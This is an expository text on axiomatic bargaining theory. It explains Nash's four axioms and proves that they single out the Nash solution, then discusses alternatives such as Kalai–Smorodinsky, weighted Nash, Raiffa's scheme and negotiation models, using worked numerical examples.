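Symmetry applies to disputes in which the parties' positions are interchangeable. If d₁ = d₂, and S contains (b, a) whenever it contains (a, b), then F₁ = F₂. S is then symmetric about the 45-degree line through d, and the award lies on that line. Symmetry excludes dictatorial schemes, which give one party as much as possible while the other stays at the disagreement payoff.

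Anonymity is a stronger axiom than symmetry. It requires that exchanging the parties' positions in any dispute also exchanges their awards. A scheme satisfies symmetry but not anonymity if it splits symmetric disputes evenly and favours whichever party the arbiter lists first in all others.

Luce and Raiffa thought the symmetry axiom was open to major ethical objections in some settings, for example when one party is a single person and the other is a whole community. Nash at first took the axiom to mean that the bargainers have equal skill, but he later withdrew that interpretation.

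Scale invariance requires that the arbitrary zero and unit of each utility scale not affect the actual outcome. If we replace every point (x₁, x₂) of S, and d as well, by (a₁x₁ + b₁, a₂x₂ + b₂), with a₁ and a₂ positive, the award must change by the same formula. Stretching or sliding the drawing along either axis therefore moves the award along with everything else.

This excludes schemes that give both parties equal gains. Kıbrıs uses an example in which the European Union and a candidate country negotiate the tariff r, between 0 and 1, that the candidate will charge on EU goods. The EU's payoff is 1 − r, the candidate's is r, and both get 0 if the talks fail. Equal gains mean a tariff of ½. Doubling the EU's payoffs leaves its preferences the same, but gains are then equal when 2(1 − r) = r, which gives a tariff of ⅔. Equal-gains schemes do satisfy a weaker axiom, translation invariance,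 which covers changes of zero but not of unit.

### Removing and adding outcomes

Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires that removing outcomes other than the award and the disagreement point leave the award unchanged. If T is a subset of S, both disputes have disagreement point d, and F(S, d) lies in T, then F(T, d) = F(S, d).

Luce and Raiffa illustrated the independence of irrelevant alternatives with two people who get nothing if they fail to agree. The two can reach any point on or below the line from ($10, $0) to ($0, $100), and the award in the example is ($5, $50). If a new rule prevents party 2 from getting more than $50, the axiom requires the award to stay at ($5, $50), although party 2 now gets the most possible and party 1 does not. The axiom therefore excludes schemes that measure an award against each party's best possible result. Kıbrıs prefers the name "contraction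 independence" because it is disputed whether the lost outcomes are irrelevant.

Monotonicity restricts how the award can change when a dispute gains outcomes. The strong form requires that if S is part of T and d is the same, then F₁(S, d) ≤ F₁(T, d) and F₂(S, d) ≤ F₂(T, d), so neither party is worse off when outcomes are added. Few schemes satisfy this, since new outcomes that mostly suit one party often reduce the other's payoff.

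The individual form of monotonicity uses each party's best payoff, the most that party can get while the other gets at least the disagreement payoff. If region T contains region S, and both have the same disagreement point d and the same best payoff for one party, the axiom requires the other party's award to be at least as large in T as in S. *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) uses this axiom in place of the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

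Suppose a mute for Matthew's trumpet made a new outcome possible, worth 6 to Luke and 12 to Matthew. Matthew's best payoff would rise from 10 to 12, while Luke's would still be 7. Under individual monotonicity, Matthew's award could not fall, but Luke's could. Under strong monotonicity, neither could fall. If the new outcome were instead worth 6 to Luke and 8 to Matthew, neither man's best payoff would change, and neither award could fall even under individual monotonicity.

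### Continuity and extreme cases

An arbiter learns the parties' utilities by asking about lotteries, and the answers contain errors. Continuity requires that small errors change the award only slightly. If a sequence of disputes (Sₙ, dₙ) approaches (S, d), the awards F(Sₙ, dₙ) must approach F(S, d).

Luce and Raiffa gave an example of a scheme that violates continuity. The parties start at (0, 0) and can divide the gains along a line from (a, 0) to (0, b). The scheme picks the end with the larger number, or the midpoint if the numbers are equal. With a = 100, the award is (100, 0) if b = 99 and (0, 101) if b = 101, so a 2% error in one party's utilities can change who gets everything.

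Luce and Raiffa recommended trying an axiom on peculiar cases before accepting it, even one that looks harmless, such as continuity. They tested continuity on disputes in which one party has very little to gain.

In both disputes the disagreement point is (0, 0), party 1 can get at most 1/n, and party 2 can get at most 1. In one, the region is a rectangle with its upper-right corner at (1/n, 1). Both parties can have their best payoff at once, so that corner is the only efficient point and must be the award. In the other, the region is the triangle below the line from (1/n, 0) to (0, 1), and along that line each party can gain only at the other's expense. Multiplying party 1's payoffs by n gives the symmetric triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Symmetry and efficiency put the award there at (½, ½), so by scale invariance the award in the original triangle is (1/(2n), ½).

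| n | Award in the rectangle | Award in the triangle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| 10 | (0.1, 1) | (0.05, 0.5) |
| 100 | (0.01, 1) | (0.005, 0.5) |

As n grows, the rectangles and triangles both shrink towards the vertical segment from (0, 0) to (0, 1). The awards in the rectangles approach (0, 1), and those in the triangles approach (0, ½). A continuous scheme would have to assign both points to the segment, but a scheme assigns only one point to each region.

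An arbiter can keep continuity as it stands and deny that the line is a dispute with a unique award, or weaken continuity so that it does not apply when the limiting region has a vertical or horizontal stretch in its upper-right boundary. Luce and Raiffa regarded the choice as mainly a matter of taste. They leaned towards the first option because no point on the line is better for both parties than disagreement, so the line already falls outside the definition of a dispute.

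Neither remedy helps much in practice. At n = 100 the two regions are still genuine disputes and every point of each is within 0.01 of the other, but Party 2's award is twice as large in one as in the other. When one party has almost nothing at stake, a small mistake about that party's utilities can halve what the other receives.

The example also depends on what counts as "approaching". Luce and Raiffa compared the entries in the payoff tables, while others compare the regions. Salonen (1996) examined three definitions in *Continuity Properties of Bargaining Solutions*, so even "similar disputes have similar awards" can be written as more than one axiom.

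### No scheme, one scheme or many

Luce and Raiffa distinguished three possible results of a list of axioms.

There may be no scheme that satisfies all the axioms. This is not uncommon, and the contradiction need not be obvious from the axioms. Suppes (1957), in *Two Formal Models for Moral Principles*, gave a simple example in which an administrator divides a good among three people. One principle is to prefer the larger total. Another is to prefer the larger total after weighting each person's share according to need, say by 2, ½ and ¼. Each is reasonable alone. But the division (1, 2, 4) has a total of 7 and a weighted total of 4, while (4, 1, 1) has a total of 6 and a weighted total of 8.75, so an administrator who held both principles would have to prefer each division to the other.

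When no scheme satisfies all the axioms, the arbiter has to give up or weaken one. For example, an arbiter might want the award to depend only on how each party ranks the outcomes. Kıbrıs reports Lloyd Shapley's 1969 proof that, for two parties, the only schemes that meet this condition are dictatorial ones and the one that always leaves both parties at the disagreement point. The usual response is to require only scale invariance, which lets the arbiter also use the parties' choices among lotteries.

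If exactly one scheme satisfies the axioms, the arbiter can defend every award by defending the axioms. Luce and Raiffa called this the ideal result. But another set of axioms may single out another scheme. Nash's axioms and those of Kalai and Smorodinsky differ in only one place, yet they single out different schemes. Nalebuff (2019) notes that negotiators can pick whichever axioms favour their own side, and describes a similar problem in a negotiation with a firm 2,000 times the size of Nalebuff's. The larger firm could buy ingredients so cheaply that the two stood to save $5 million, and each side could frame the question of how to split the savings in the way that suited it. This is another reason to agree on a scheme before any dispute arises.

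Many schemes may also satisfy the list. Suppes described strong efficiency as a very weak moral principle. He thought an administrator who ignored it would be "stoned out of office", but it rarely settles what to do. Longer lists can leave many schemes too. *Risk sensitivity, independence of irrelevant alternatives and continuity of bargaining solutions* (Wakker, de Koster and colleagues, 1983) describes all the schemes that satisfy individual rationality, efficiency, scale invariance and independence of irrelevant alternatives. Without symmetry, many schemes remain, and they differ in how much weight they give each party.

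When several schemes satisfy the axioms, Luce and Raiffa wrote, any of them is acceptable unless some of its awards look unfair. If they do, the arbiter should work out why and add an axiom that rules out the problem. They suggested, for example, a ban on hedging, where a scheme is grossly unfair to one party in some disputes and to the other party in others. A defender of such a scheme might argue that the injustices balance out, but this requires knowing how likely each kind of dispute is, which an arbiter seldom does.

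### Only payoffs count

All these axioms rest on an unlisted assumption, welfarism. A scheme takes only the region and the disagreement point as input, so two disputes that share both must get the same payoffs, whatever the parties are dividing and why. An arbiter therefore cannot consider that Luke moved in first, or that Matthew once promised to give up the trumpet, unless that changes the men's utilities or the disagreement point.

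De Clippel (2009), in *Axiomatic Bargaining on Economic Environments with Lotteries*, shows how much this leaves out by describing five disputes that have the same drawing. In each, A and B may use lotteries and get nothing if they fail to agree. The payoff region is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4), so symmetry and efficiency require an award of (2, 2). The last column gives one way to reach it.

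| What they can divide | A's payoff | B's payoff | An award worth (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 in whole dollars | dollars | dollars | $2 each |
| Profits of up to $16 for A or $4 for B | dollars ÷ 4 | dollars | a coin toss between $16 for A and $4 for B |
| $4 in whole dollars | dollars² ÷ 4 | 0, 1.75, 3, 3.75 or 4 for $0 to $4 | a coin toss for the $4 |
| Profits of up to $16 for A or $4 for B | √dollars | dollars | $4 for A and $2 for B |
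| Four apples and four bananas | half the number of fruits | √(apples × bananas) | two apples and two bananas each |

The two people are plainly in the same position only in the top row, where both can get the same money and have the same attitude to it. The symmetry axiom nevertheless applies to all five disputes. De Clippel argues only that there is no straightforward case for treating them alike, not that the awards are wrong.

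An arbiter might reasonably treat them differently. One could ask each person what guaranteed sum of money would be as good as the award, and make the two sums equal. This gives $2 each in the top row. When the profits can reach $16, it gives the equivalent of $3.20 each if A is neutral about risk (second row) and about $2.44 each if A dislikes risk (fourth row).

The economist John Roemer objected that the axioms get most of their force from welfarism. *Welfarism and Axiomatic Bargaining Theory* (1990) restates Nash's four axioms for schemes that choose among actual alternatives, and lotteries over them, instead of among payoffs. The restated axioms hardly restrict the scheme. For any finite number of disputes, and any choice of efficient awards that does not directly contradict an axiom, some continuous scheme satisfies all four axioms and makes exactly those awards. The restated axioms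 do not link disputes between people with different tastes, even when the drawings of their payoffs are identical, so an award in one does not constrain the award in another.

De Clippel replies that one further axiom restores Nash's result without assuming welfarism. The axiom requires that the award not depend on how the parties rank things that are not on offer. The equal-money scheme breaks it, because that scheme depends on how A compares a lottery with a guaranteed $2.44, which nobody can give A when profits come in whole dollars. De Clippel adds the axiom to versions of Nash's axioms for actual outcomes, along with some technical conditions, and proves that only Nash's scheme satisfies them all. The same approach works for Kalai and Smorodinsky's scheme if the parties bargain over at least two goods.

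The extra axiom also has an awkward extreme case, which de Clippel points out. Suppose that the only possible outcomes are an apple for Luke, a house for Matthew, or nothing for either. Luke can only want a higher chance of the apple, and Matthew a higher chance of the house. The arbiter must ignore how much either man values his prize compared with anything else, because that is a preference about things not on offer. The award is therefore a fair coin toss, whatever the two prizes are.

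Navarro and Veszteg (2025), in *On welfarism and scale invariance*, tested both properties in laboratory bargaining, assuming that the bargainers were selfish. Bargains generally stayed the same when the experimenters shifted the zero of a payoff scale, but not when they changed its unit. When the relevant information about each bargainer's payoffs was private, the results supported both welfarism and scale invariance.

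## Deriving Nash's solution from four axioms

Four of these axioms are enough to fix Luke's share of the nights. Nash proved in 1950 that only one scheme satisfies efficiency, symmetry, scale invariance and independence of irrelevant alternatives together. An arbiter who uses it considers the outcomes that give neither party less than the disagreement point d, and picks the one with the largest product of gains:

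(x₁ − d₁) × (x₂ − d₂).

Economists call this award the Nash solution. It is an outcome that the two players reach by agreement or receive from an arbiter, unlike the equilibria that Nash proved to exist.

### Luke and Matthew's award

Let the disagreement point be the security levels, (3.25, 2.80). If Luke plays on a share t of the nights, the payoffs are (4 + 3t, 10 − 7t), so Luke gains 0.75 + 3t and Matthew gains 7.2 − 7t. The product is

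(0.75 + 3t)(7.2 − 7t) = 5.4 + 16.35t − 21t²,

which is largest at t = 16.35/42, or about 0.389. Luke plays on about seven nights in eighteen, and the payoffs are about (5.17, 7.28). The product is 8.58 there, compared with 5.4 if Matthew plays every night and 0.75 if Luke does. Braithwaite's 17/43 would give Luke about two more nights a year.

If the arbiter gave Luke one more night in a hundred, Luke's gain would rise by 0.03, which is 1.56% of 1.92, and Matthew's would fall by 0.07, which is 1.56% of 4.48. At any smaller t, an extra night for Luke would raise his gain by a larger percentage than it lowered Matthew's, and at any larger t, by a smaller percentage. These percentages do not depend on the units of utility, so the arbiter can balance them without comparing the two men's utilities.

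### Bill and Jack

Nash illustrated the scheme with two people who can barter but have no money. Each person's utility for a bundle is the sum of their utilities for the items in it.

| Item | Owner | Utility to Bill | Utility to Jack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book | Bill | 2 | 4 |
| Whip | Bill | 2 | 2 |
| Ball | Bill | 2 | 1 |
| Bat | Bill | 2 | 2 |
| Box | Bill | 4 | 1 |
| Pen | Jack | 10 | 1 |
| Toy | Jack | 4 | 1 |
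| Knife | Jack | 6 | 2 |
| Hat | Jack | 2 | 2 |

In the Nash solution, Bill gives Jack the book, whip, ball and bat, and Jack gives Bill the pen, toy and knife. Bill gives up 8 units of utility and receives 20, a gain of 12. Jack gives up 4 and receives 9, a gain of 5. The product of their gains is 60.

Bill gives Jack the ball although its utility number is higher for Bill than for Jack. If Bill kept it, he would gain 14 and Jack would gain 4, and the product of their gains would fall to 56. An arbiter who maximized the sum of the gains would leave the ball with Bill, but that sum depends on the units chosen for each man's utility.

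The solution changes if the numbers are dollar values and Bill and Jack can pay each other. The most valuable trade would then exchange only the book, pen, toy and knife, for a total gain of $18, and Bill would pay Jack $9 so that each gained $9. Nash pointed out that the two always make the same money profit when both measure utility in money.

### The proof

The first half of the proof is to check that the product scheme gives exactly one award in every dispute and satisfies the axioms. A largest product exists because the region is closed and bounded. Only one point has it, because the midpoint of two such points would have a larger product and would also be in the region, which is convex. For example, gains of (2, 8) and (8, 2) both have the product 16, but their midpoint, (5, 5), has the product 25.

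- **Efficiency:** If another outcome were better for one party and no worse for the other, its product would be larger.
- **Symmetry:** In a symmetric dispute, swapping the two payoffs of the award gives a point with the same product. Since only one point has the largest product, the two payoffs must be equal.
- **Scale invariance:** Moving the zero of a scale does not change the gains. Changing the unit multiplies every product by the same number, so the largest remains the largest.
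- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** A point with the largest product in a region also has the largest product in any part of the region that contains it.

The other half is to show that no other scheme will do. Take any scheme that satisfies the four axioms, and any dispute.

1. Rescale the dispute so that the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the point with the largest product is (1, 1). For Luke, subtract 3.25 from each payoff and divide by 1.918. For Matthew, subtract 2.80 and divide by 4.475. By scale invariance, if the scheme picks (1, 1) in the rescaled dispute, it picks the Nash solution in the original one.

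2. Show that no point of the rescaled region has coordinates that add up to more than 2. Suppose that some point (x, y) did. The region is convex, so it contains the straight line from (1, 1) to (x, y). A small fraction s of the way along that line, the product is 1 + s(x + y − 2) + s²(x − 1)(y − 1). If s is small enough, the middle term outweighs the last one, and the product is greater than 1. But 1 is the largest product in the region, so no such point exists.

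3. Enclose the region in a triangle that has one side on the line x + y = 2 and is symmetric about the 45-degree line. A large enough triangle always works because the region is bounded. For Luke and Matthew, the corners can be (−2, −2), (4, −2) and (−2, 4). The rescaled din is at (−1.17, −0.18), silence is at (−0.65, −0.40), and the two solos lie on the line x + y = 2.

4. Apply the scheme to the triangle. Symmetry puts the award on the 45-degree line, and efficiency puts it on the line x + y = 2. The two lines cross at (1, 1).

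5. Cut the triangle back to the original region. The region is part of the triangle, has the same disagreement point and contains (1, 1), so by independence (1, 1) is still the award.

Nash drew a square instead of a triangle, but the argument is the same.

Most of the triangle consists of outcomes that Luke and Matthew can never reach. The arbiter first settles an imaginary dispute in which the men's positions are identical, then uses independence to apply the same award to the real one. Nash defended this step by arguing that if two people think an award is fair when they could choose anything in the larger region, they should be willing to promise not to seek outcomes outside a smaller region that contains the award. That promise puts them in the smaller dispute. Kalai and Smorodinsky's monotonicity axiom arose from doubts about this step.

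The point (1, 1) does not mean that the two men gain equally. Luce and Raiffa reported that many readers had made a similar mistake about Nash's paper, thinking that it implicitly compared the two people's utilities because it set both to zero at the disagreement point. Luce and Raiffa therefore stated the scheme for any choice of zeros, as in the formula above.

One can also describe the award by weighting each man's gains. On the efficient line, 7 times Luke's payoff plus 3 times Matthew's is 58, the largest value in the region. At the Nash solution, 7 times Luke's gain equals 3 times Matthew's, since both are 13.425. With weights of 7 and 3, the award gives both the largest weighted total and equal weighted gains. As Matveenko explains in *Bargaining powers, a surface of weights*, Lloyd Shapley used such weights in 1969 to link the Nash solution to schemes that maximize total utility and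 to schemes that equalize gains. The weights come from the dispute itself, so they are not evidence that a unit of utility matters more to one man than to the other.

### Without symmetry

The proof uses symmetry only to find the award in the triangle. Suppose that an arbiter drops this axiom but still requires that neither party fall below the disagreement point. The arbiter can then choose another point on the upper edge of the triangle, and the remaining axioms carry that choice over to every other dispute. This leads to the weighted Nash solutions, which Kıbrıs defines as the outcomes that maximize

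(x₁ − d₁)ᵖ × (x₂ − d₂)¹⁻ᵖ.

The number p, between 0 and 1, is the first party's weight. Setting p = ½ gives Nash's scheme. When p is 0 or 1, one party receives as much as possible and the other has no influence on the award.

For Luke and Matthew, the weighted award gives Luke a share t = 1.279p − 0.25 of the nights, where p is his weight, as long as t lies between 0 and 1. He plays on 18% of the nights with p = ⅓ and on 60% with p = ⅔. He needs a weight of 0.587 to get half the nights. Below 0.196 he gets none, and above 0.978 he gets all of them. Without the symmetry axiom, the other axioms therefore allow any division of the nights, so someone has to choose p.

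Anbarci and Sun credit Harsanyi and Selten with proposing these schemes and deriving them from axioms in 1972. Writers often call p "bargaining power", but it can also reflect the number of people on each side. Kalai's *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining* (1977) obtains the weights by copying the parties. If Matthew had a flatmate who played in the same trumpet sessions and had the same utilities, the product of all three people's gains would contain Matthew's gain twice, which is equivalent to p = ⅓. Treating the three people symmetrically would then reduce Luke's share of the nights from 39% to 18%. This is one answer to Luce and Raiffa's worry about treating a single person and a whole community symmetrically.

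### Without efficiency

The efficiency axiom is almost unnecessary. Roth's *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem* (1977) replaces it with the requirement that both parties get more than at the disagreement point, and proves that Nash's scheme is still the only one that satisfies the axioms.

Suppose that the disagreement point is (0, 0), the region is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2), and a scheme awards (½, ½), which wastes half of the possible gains. If we halve both parties' utilities, the triangle shrinks to the one with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and scale invariance requires an award of (¼, ¼). But the small triangle is part of the large one and contains (½, ½), so independence requires the award to stay at (½, ½). Therefore no scheme that satisfies both axioms can award (½, ½) in the large triangle.

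The same method rules out any inefficient award. We pick a point that is better for one party and no worse for the other, and shrink the region until that point lands on the old award. Independence then requires the award to stay in place but scale invariance requires it to move, so an inefficient award cannot satisfy both axioms.

The argument fails only when the award is the disagreement point, because shrinking gains of zero has no effect. Roth noted that the theorem still holds if one requires only that neither party lose and excludes the scheme that always leaves both parties at the disagreement point.

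An arbiter who accepts the other axioms therefore does not need to argue separately for efficiency. Luce and Raiffa doubted that real bargainers reach efficient outcomes. By the same result, if bargainers regularly gain something but stop short of the efficient line, their behavior must also violate either scale invariance or independence.

### One scheme for each missing axiom

None of the four axioms follows from the other three, since for each axiom there is a scheme that violates it and satisfies the rest.

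| Scheme | Axiom it breaks | Luke's share of nights | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash's | none | 38.9% | (5.17, 7.28) |
| Weighted Nash, p = ⅓ | symmetry | 17.6% | (4.53, 8.77) |
| Equal gains | scale invariance | 64.5% | (5.94, 5.49) |
| Raiffa's steps | independence | 44.5% | (5.33, 6.89) |
| Always disagree | efficiency | none agreed | (3.25, 2.80) |

The equal-gains scheme needs one extra rule to be strongly efficient. Once the parties' gains are equal, if one party can still gain without making the other worse off, that party receives the extra amount.

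Raiffa's scheme, from 1951, starts at the disagreement point and moves in steps. At each step, the arbiter finds the most that each party could get while the other stays at the current payoff, then moves each party halfway to that maximum. From (3.25, 2.80), Luke could rise to 7 and Matthew to 10, so the first step ends at (5.125, 6.40). From there, Luke could rise to 5.54 and Matthew to 7.375, so the second step ends on the efficient line at (5.33, 6.89).

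Raiffa's award breaks independence because it depends on the maximums of 7 and 10. If the efficient line continued in both directions until one man's gain reached zero, Raiffa's first step would land on the Nash solution. Nash's award is the same whether or not the line continues.

### Concessions

A party who rejects an axiom may still accept the award if fair negotiation would lead to it. Nash wanted to support his solution with both axioms and a model of negotiation. The Nash program is the search for negotiation procedures that lead to a given scheme's award. Duman and Trockel trace the name to the introduction of Nash's 1953 article, and cite Roberto Serrano's opinion that the program is still worth pursuing after sixty-seven years.

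The oldest of these models, which the economist Frederik Zeuthen described in 1930, predates game theory. Each party makes a demand, and the party that would lose the smaller percentage of its gain by accepting the other's demand has to make a concession. John Harsanyi pointed out in 1956 that this bargaining process leads to the Nash solution.

Suppose that Luke and Matthew each demand every night. Luke gains 3.75 under his own demand and 0.75 under Matthew's, so he would lose 80% of his gain by giving in. Matthew would lose 97%, since his gain would fall from 7.2 to 0.2. Luke would therefore rather hold out than accept 0.75 as long as the chance of a breakdown is below 80%, while Matthew would hold out at any chance up to 97%. Luke concedes because Matthew is willing to run the greater risk.

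Algebra shows that the party who concedes is always the one whose demand has the smaller product of gains. Here the product is 0.75 for Luke's demand and 5.4 for Matthew's, so Luke concedes. To avoid having to concede again at once, he must propose an award with a product of at least 5.4, which means asking for at most 78% of the nights. If he asks for 75%, the product is 5.85, and Matthew must then concede by offering Luke at least 3%. Each concession raises the product, so the two demands converge on 39% of the nights for Luke.

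Luce and Raiffa called the concession rule arbitrary as it stands. Harsanyi derived it from assumptions about behaviour, including that each party knows how likely the other thinks it is to concede. Luce and Raiffa found the result hard to interpret as either a description of bargaining or advice, but they saw merit in it as a procedure that two people might accept as fair before they had a particular dispute to settle.

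### Simultaneous demands

In Nash's own model, each player names a demand without seeing the other's. If the two demands are compatible, both players get what they asked for, and otherwise they get their disagreement payoffs. (The 1953 version begins with a stage in which the players choose threats.)

This game has too many equilibria to single out one division of the nights. If Matthew demands 10, Luke can do no better than to demand 4, and if Luke demands 4, Matthew can do no better than to demand 10. The same is true at every point on the efficient line.

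Nash's remedy was to "smooth" the game by giving demands that slightly exceed what is possible some chance of success, which falls smoothly towards zero as the excess grows. For Luke and Matthew, let s be the amount by which 7 times Luke's demand plus 3 times Matthew's exceeds 58, and suppose the demands succeed with probability e to the power −s² whenever s is positive.

Each man raises his demand until asking for a 1% larger gain would lower the chance of success by 1%. Asking for 1% more raises s by 1% of 7 times the gain for Luke, and by 1% of 3 times the gain for Matthew. Since the chance depends only on s, both demands can be optimal only if 7 times Luke's gain equals 3 times Matthew's. This is the Nash solution, apart from a small overshoot that disappears as the smoothing shrinks. With this formula, s is about 0.037 and the demands succeed 99.9% of the time.

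Luce and Raiffa accepted the mathematics but called the smoothing "a completely artificial mathematical" escape, and asked whether it would matter to the players. They thought the unsmoothed game has no single solution unless the players have already committed themselves to Nash's solution, which is then an arbitrated award.

In *The Agencies Method for Modeling Coalitions and Cooperation in Games*, Nash (2008) later studied a repeated game in which each of two players accepts the other as agent for both with a probability that rises smoothly with what the other offers. To Nash's surprise, the outcome moved away from the expected one when the two players' probabilities were not equally smooth. Nash suggested that equal smoothing was justified if the uncertainty concerned the exact location of the efficient boundary, since that would affect both players impartially. The variable s above fits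 this interpretation because it measures how far the two demands together exceed the line. If the uncertainty came from each man's temperament, it might not be equal, and the argument for the Nash solution would fail.

### Guesses about the other side

In a model that Anbar and Kalai published in 1978, the Nash solution follows from what each party expects the other to demand. Suppose Luke thinks Matthew is equally likely to demand any gain from 0 to 7.2. If Luke's demand leaves Matthew a gain of 7.2 − 7t, it succeeds with probability (7.2 − 7t)/7.2. Luke's expected gain is then the product of the two gains divided by 7.2, so he maximizes it by demanding his payoff in the Nash solution. If Matthew thinks Luke is equally likely to demand any gain from 0 to 3.75, Matthew also demands his payoff in the Nash solution, and the two demands are compatible.

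The weakness is in the guesses. Even if Luke plays every night, Matthew gains 0.2, so Luke has no reason to expect a demand below that. Nakayama (1988), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution as Mutual Expected-Utility Maximization*, cites Roth's objection that such models do not explain how players come to hold these beliefs, and tries to supply the explanation with three axioms:

- The beliefs lead the players to an efficient outcome.
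- That outcome is the most probable one under the beliefs.
- The beliefs do not change when the payoff region changes very slightly.

Nakayama proved that under these conditions the players always demand the Nash solution. Their beliefs need to resemble the "equally likely" pattern only near that solution. But the players' beliefs must still fit together, and those of two strangers who bargain once may not.

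### Arguing over schemes

Bargainers can also argue about principles instead of payoffs. Kıbrıs describes a 1986 game by Eric van Damme in which each player proposes an arbitration scheme. If the two schemes give conflicting awards, neither player may receive more than their own scheme gave them. The players then apply both schemes to the reduced region and repeat the process.

Suppose Luke names Raiffa's steps, which give him 44.5% of the nights, and Matthew names Nash's scheme, which gives Luke 38.9%. These choices limit Luke's payoff to 5.33 and Matthew's to 7.28. Nash's award is still available, so by the independence axiom it does not change. Raiffa's steps depend on the players' maximum payoffs, so the new limits reduce Luke's share under them to 41.5%. Further rounds bring his share closer and closer to 38.9%. Van Damme proved that, for a large class of schemes, the only equilibrium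 is for both players to name Nash's.

This is one way to handle the problem that each party to a dispute will favour the scheme that suits them. However, the result depends on the rule for reducing the region, and that rule suits a scheme that satisfies independence.

### Alternating offers

In 1982 Ariel Rubinstein modelled bargaining as a sequence of offers with no fixed end. One player proposes a division, and the other either accepts it or makes a counter-offer after a delay. Both players lose from delay. The game has exactly one equilibrium in which neither player relies on a threat they would not carry out, and in that equilibrium the second player accepts the first offer.

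Suppose two people are dividing $100, their utility is proportional to money, and each round of delay reduces the money's value by 10%. The first player keeps x and offers 100 − x. The second player could reject this and keep x in the next round, which is worth 0.9x now, so the first player has to offer exactly 0.9x. Solving 100 − x = 0.9x gives x = $52.63. If each delay reduces the value by only 1%, x is $50.25. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky proved in 1986 that the outcome approaches the Nash solution as the players become more patient.

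The limit is different when one player is less patient. If money loses value twice as fast for one player as for the other, the more patient player's share approaches two thirds, which is the weighted Nash solution with p = ⅔. So the model supports symmetry only for equally patient players, and an arbiter can interpret unequal weights as differences in patience.

### A rich person and a poor person divide $100

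Luce and Raiffa tested the scheme's fairness with an example in which two people can divide $100 if they agree how, and otherwise get nothing. If both have utilities proportional to money, the Nash solution is $50 each. But suppose one is rich and selfish and the other is poor. The rich person's utility is still proportional to money. The poor person cannot afford to gamble, and values a sure $25 as much as a 73% chance of the whole $100.

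| Rich person's / poor person's money | Poor person's utility | Selfish rich person's utility | Product | Considerate rich person's utility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 / $100 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.000 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| $25 / $75 | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.245 | 0.30 | 0.294 |
| $50 / $50 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.450 | 0.85 | 0.765 |
| $75 / $25 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.548 | 1.00 | 0.730 |
| $100 / $0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.000 | 0.90 | 0.000 |

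If the rich person is selfish, the product is largest when the rich person gets $75 and the poor person gets $25. The rich person might even call this division fair, arguing that $25 does at least as much for the poor person as $75 does for the rich one. Critics cited the example to show that Nash's axioms are not ethically fair.

Luce and Raiffa replied that the critics were asking a fair scheme to produce a fair result from an unfair situation. They held that the scheme is fair only after taking the parties' strategic positions into account, and the poor person's position is weak. If the rich person demands $75 and the poor person demands an even split, the rich person would lose a third of the utility at stake by giving in, from 0.75 to 0.50. The poor person would lose only 19%, from 0.90 to 0.73, so under Zeuthen's rule the poor person has to concede.

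The last two columns show Luce and Raiffa's other case, in which the rich person cares about the poor one and would rather take $75 than the whole $100. The poor person's utilities have not changed, but the award is now $50 each, so the poor person's share depends on how generous the rich person is.

The reply is convincing about what two such people would agree on by themselves, but less convincing for an arbiter, since the poor person may have asked for help because bargaining goes badly for the poor. The arbiter also can't correct the award within Nash's axioms by giving the poor person's needs more weight. If the arbiter multiplied all the poor person's utilities by ten, every product in the table would be ten times as large, and the rich person would still get $75.

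## Using monotonicity in place of independence

Of Nash's four axioms, independence of irrelevant alternatives has drawn the most objections. Nash's proof uses it to apply the award for a large symmetric triangle of payoffs, most of which Luke and Matthew can never reach, to the evenings they have to share. An arbiter who distrusts that step can replace the axiom with individual monotonicity and keep the other three. Again, only one scheme satisfies all four axioms, and it gives Luke 45% of the nights instead of the 39% he gets under Nash's scheme.

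### What a party could have hoped for

In a dispute described by Luce and Raiffa, two parties can agree on any point on the line from ($10, $0) to ($0, $100), and neither gets anything without an agreement. Independence keeps the award at ($5, $50) even if a new rule prevents party 2 from getting more than $50.

Critics of the independence axiom reverse the order of events. Suppose the two parties have agreed on an award under the limit, and then learn that there is no limit. Party 2 could now get as much as $100, and may reasonably ask for more than before. If so, the award has to depend on outcomes that nobody chooses.

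By 1957, Luce and Raiffa found this argument weaker than they once had. They replied that a bargaining dispute has a natural reference point, the status quo, which shows that some aspirations are "merely empty dreams". Party 2 can get $100 only if party 1 signs an agreement that gives party 1 nothing, and party 1 has no reason to sign it.

The reply works for the $100, but the limit also removes ($4, $60), which would leave party 1 $4 better off than no agreement. A critic can accept that party 2 was never going to get $100 and still think that losing the chance of $60 weakens party 2's claim.

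### An improvement that costs one party

Kalai and Smorodinsky found a case that does not depend on one party's highest possible payoff. The study notes *Kalai-Smorodinsky Solution to Bargaining Problems* (2015) reproduce the numbers. The disagreement point is (0, 0), and the payoff region has corners (0, 0), (0, 1), (0.75, 0.75) and (1, 0). Adding new outcomes enlarges the region, whose corners become (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0.7) and (1, 0). Whatever payoff party 1 demands, party 2 can now get at least as much as before, and usually more.

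| If party 1 gets | Most party 2 could get before | Most party 2 can get after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.775 |
| 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.70 |

In the smaller region, Nash's scheme picks (0.75, 0.75). In the larger one, it picks (1, 0.7), where the product of gains is 0.7. Party 2's payoff has fallen even though its options have improved, which violates monotonicity. This does not contradict independence, because (1, 0.7) was not available in the smaller region.

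A defender of Nash's scheme can point out that it depends on how much one party loses when the other gains, while the critics look at how much there is to share. In the smaller region, once party 1 has 0.75, party 2 loses three units for each further unit party 1 gains. In the larger region, party 2 loses only 0.3. Moving from an equal split of about 0.77 each to (1, 0.7) lowers party 2's gain by 9% and raises party 1's by 30%.

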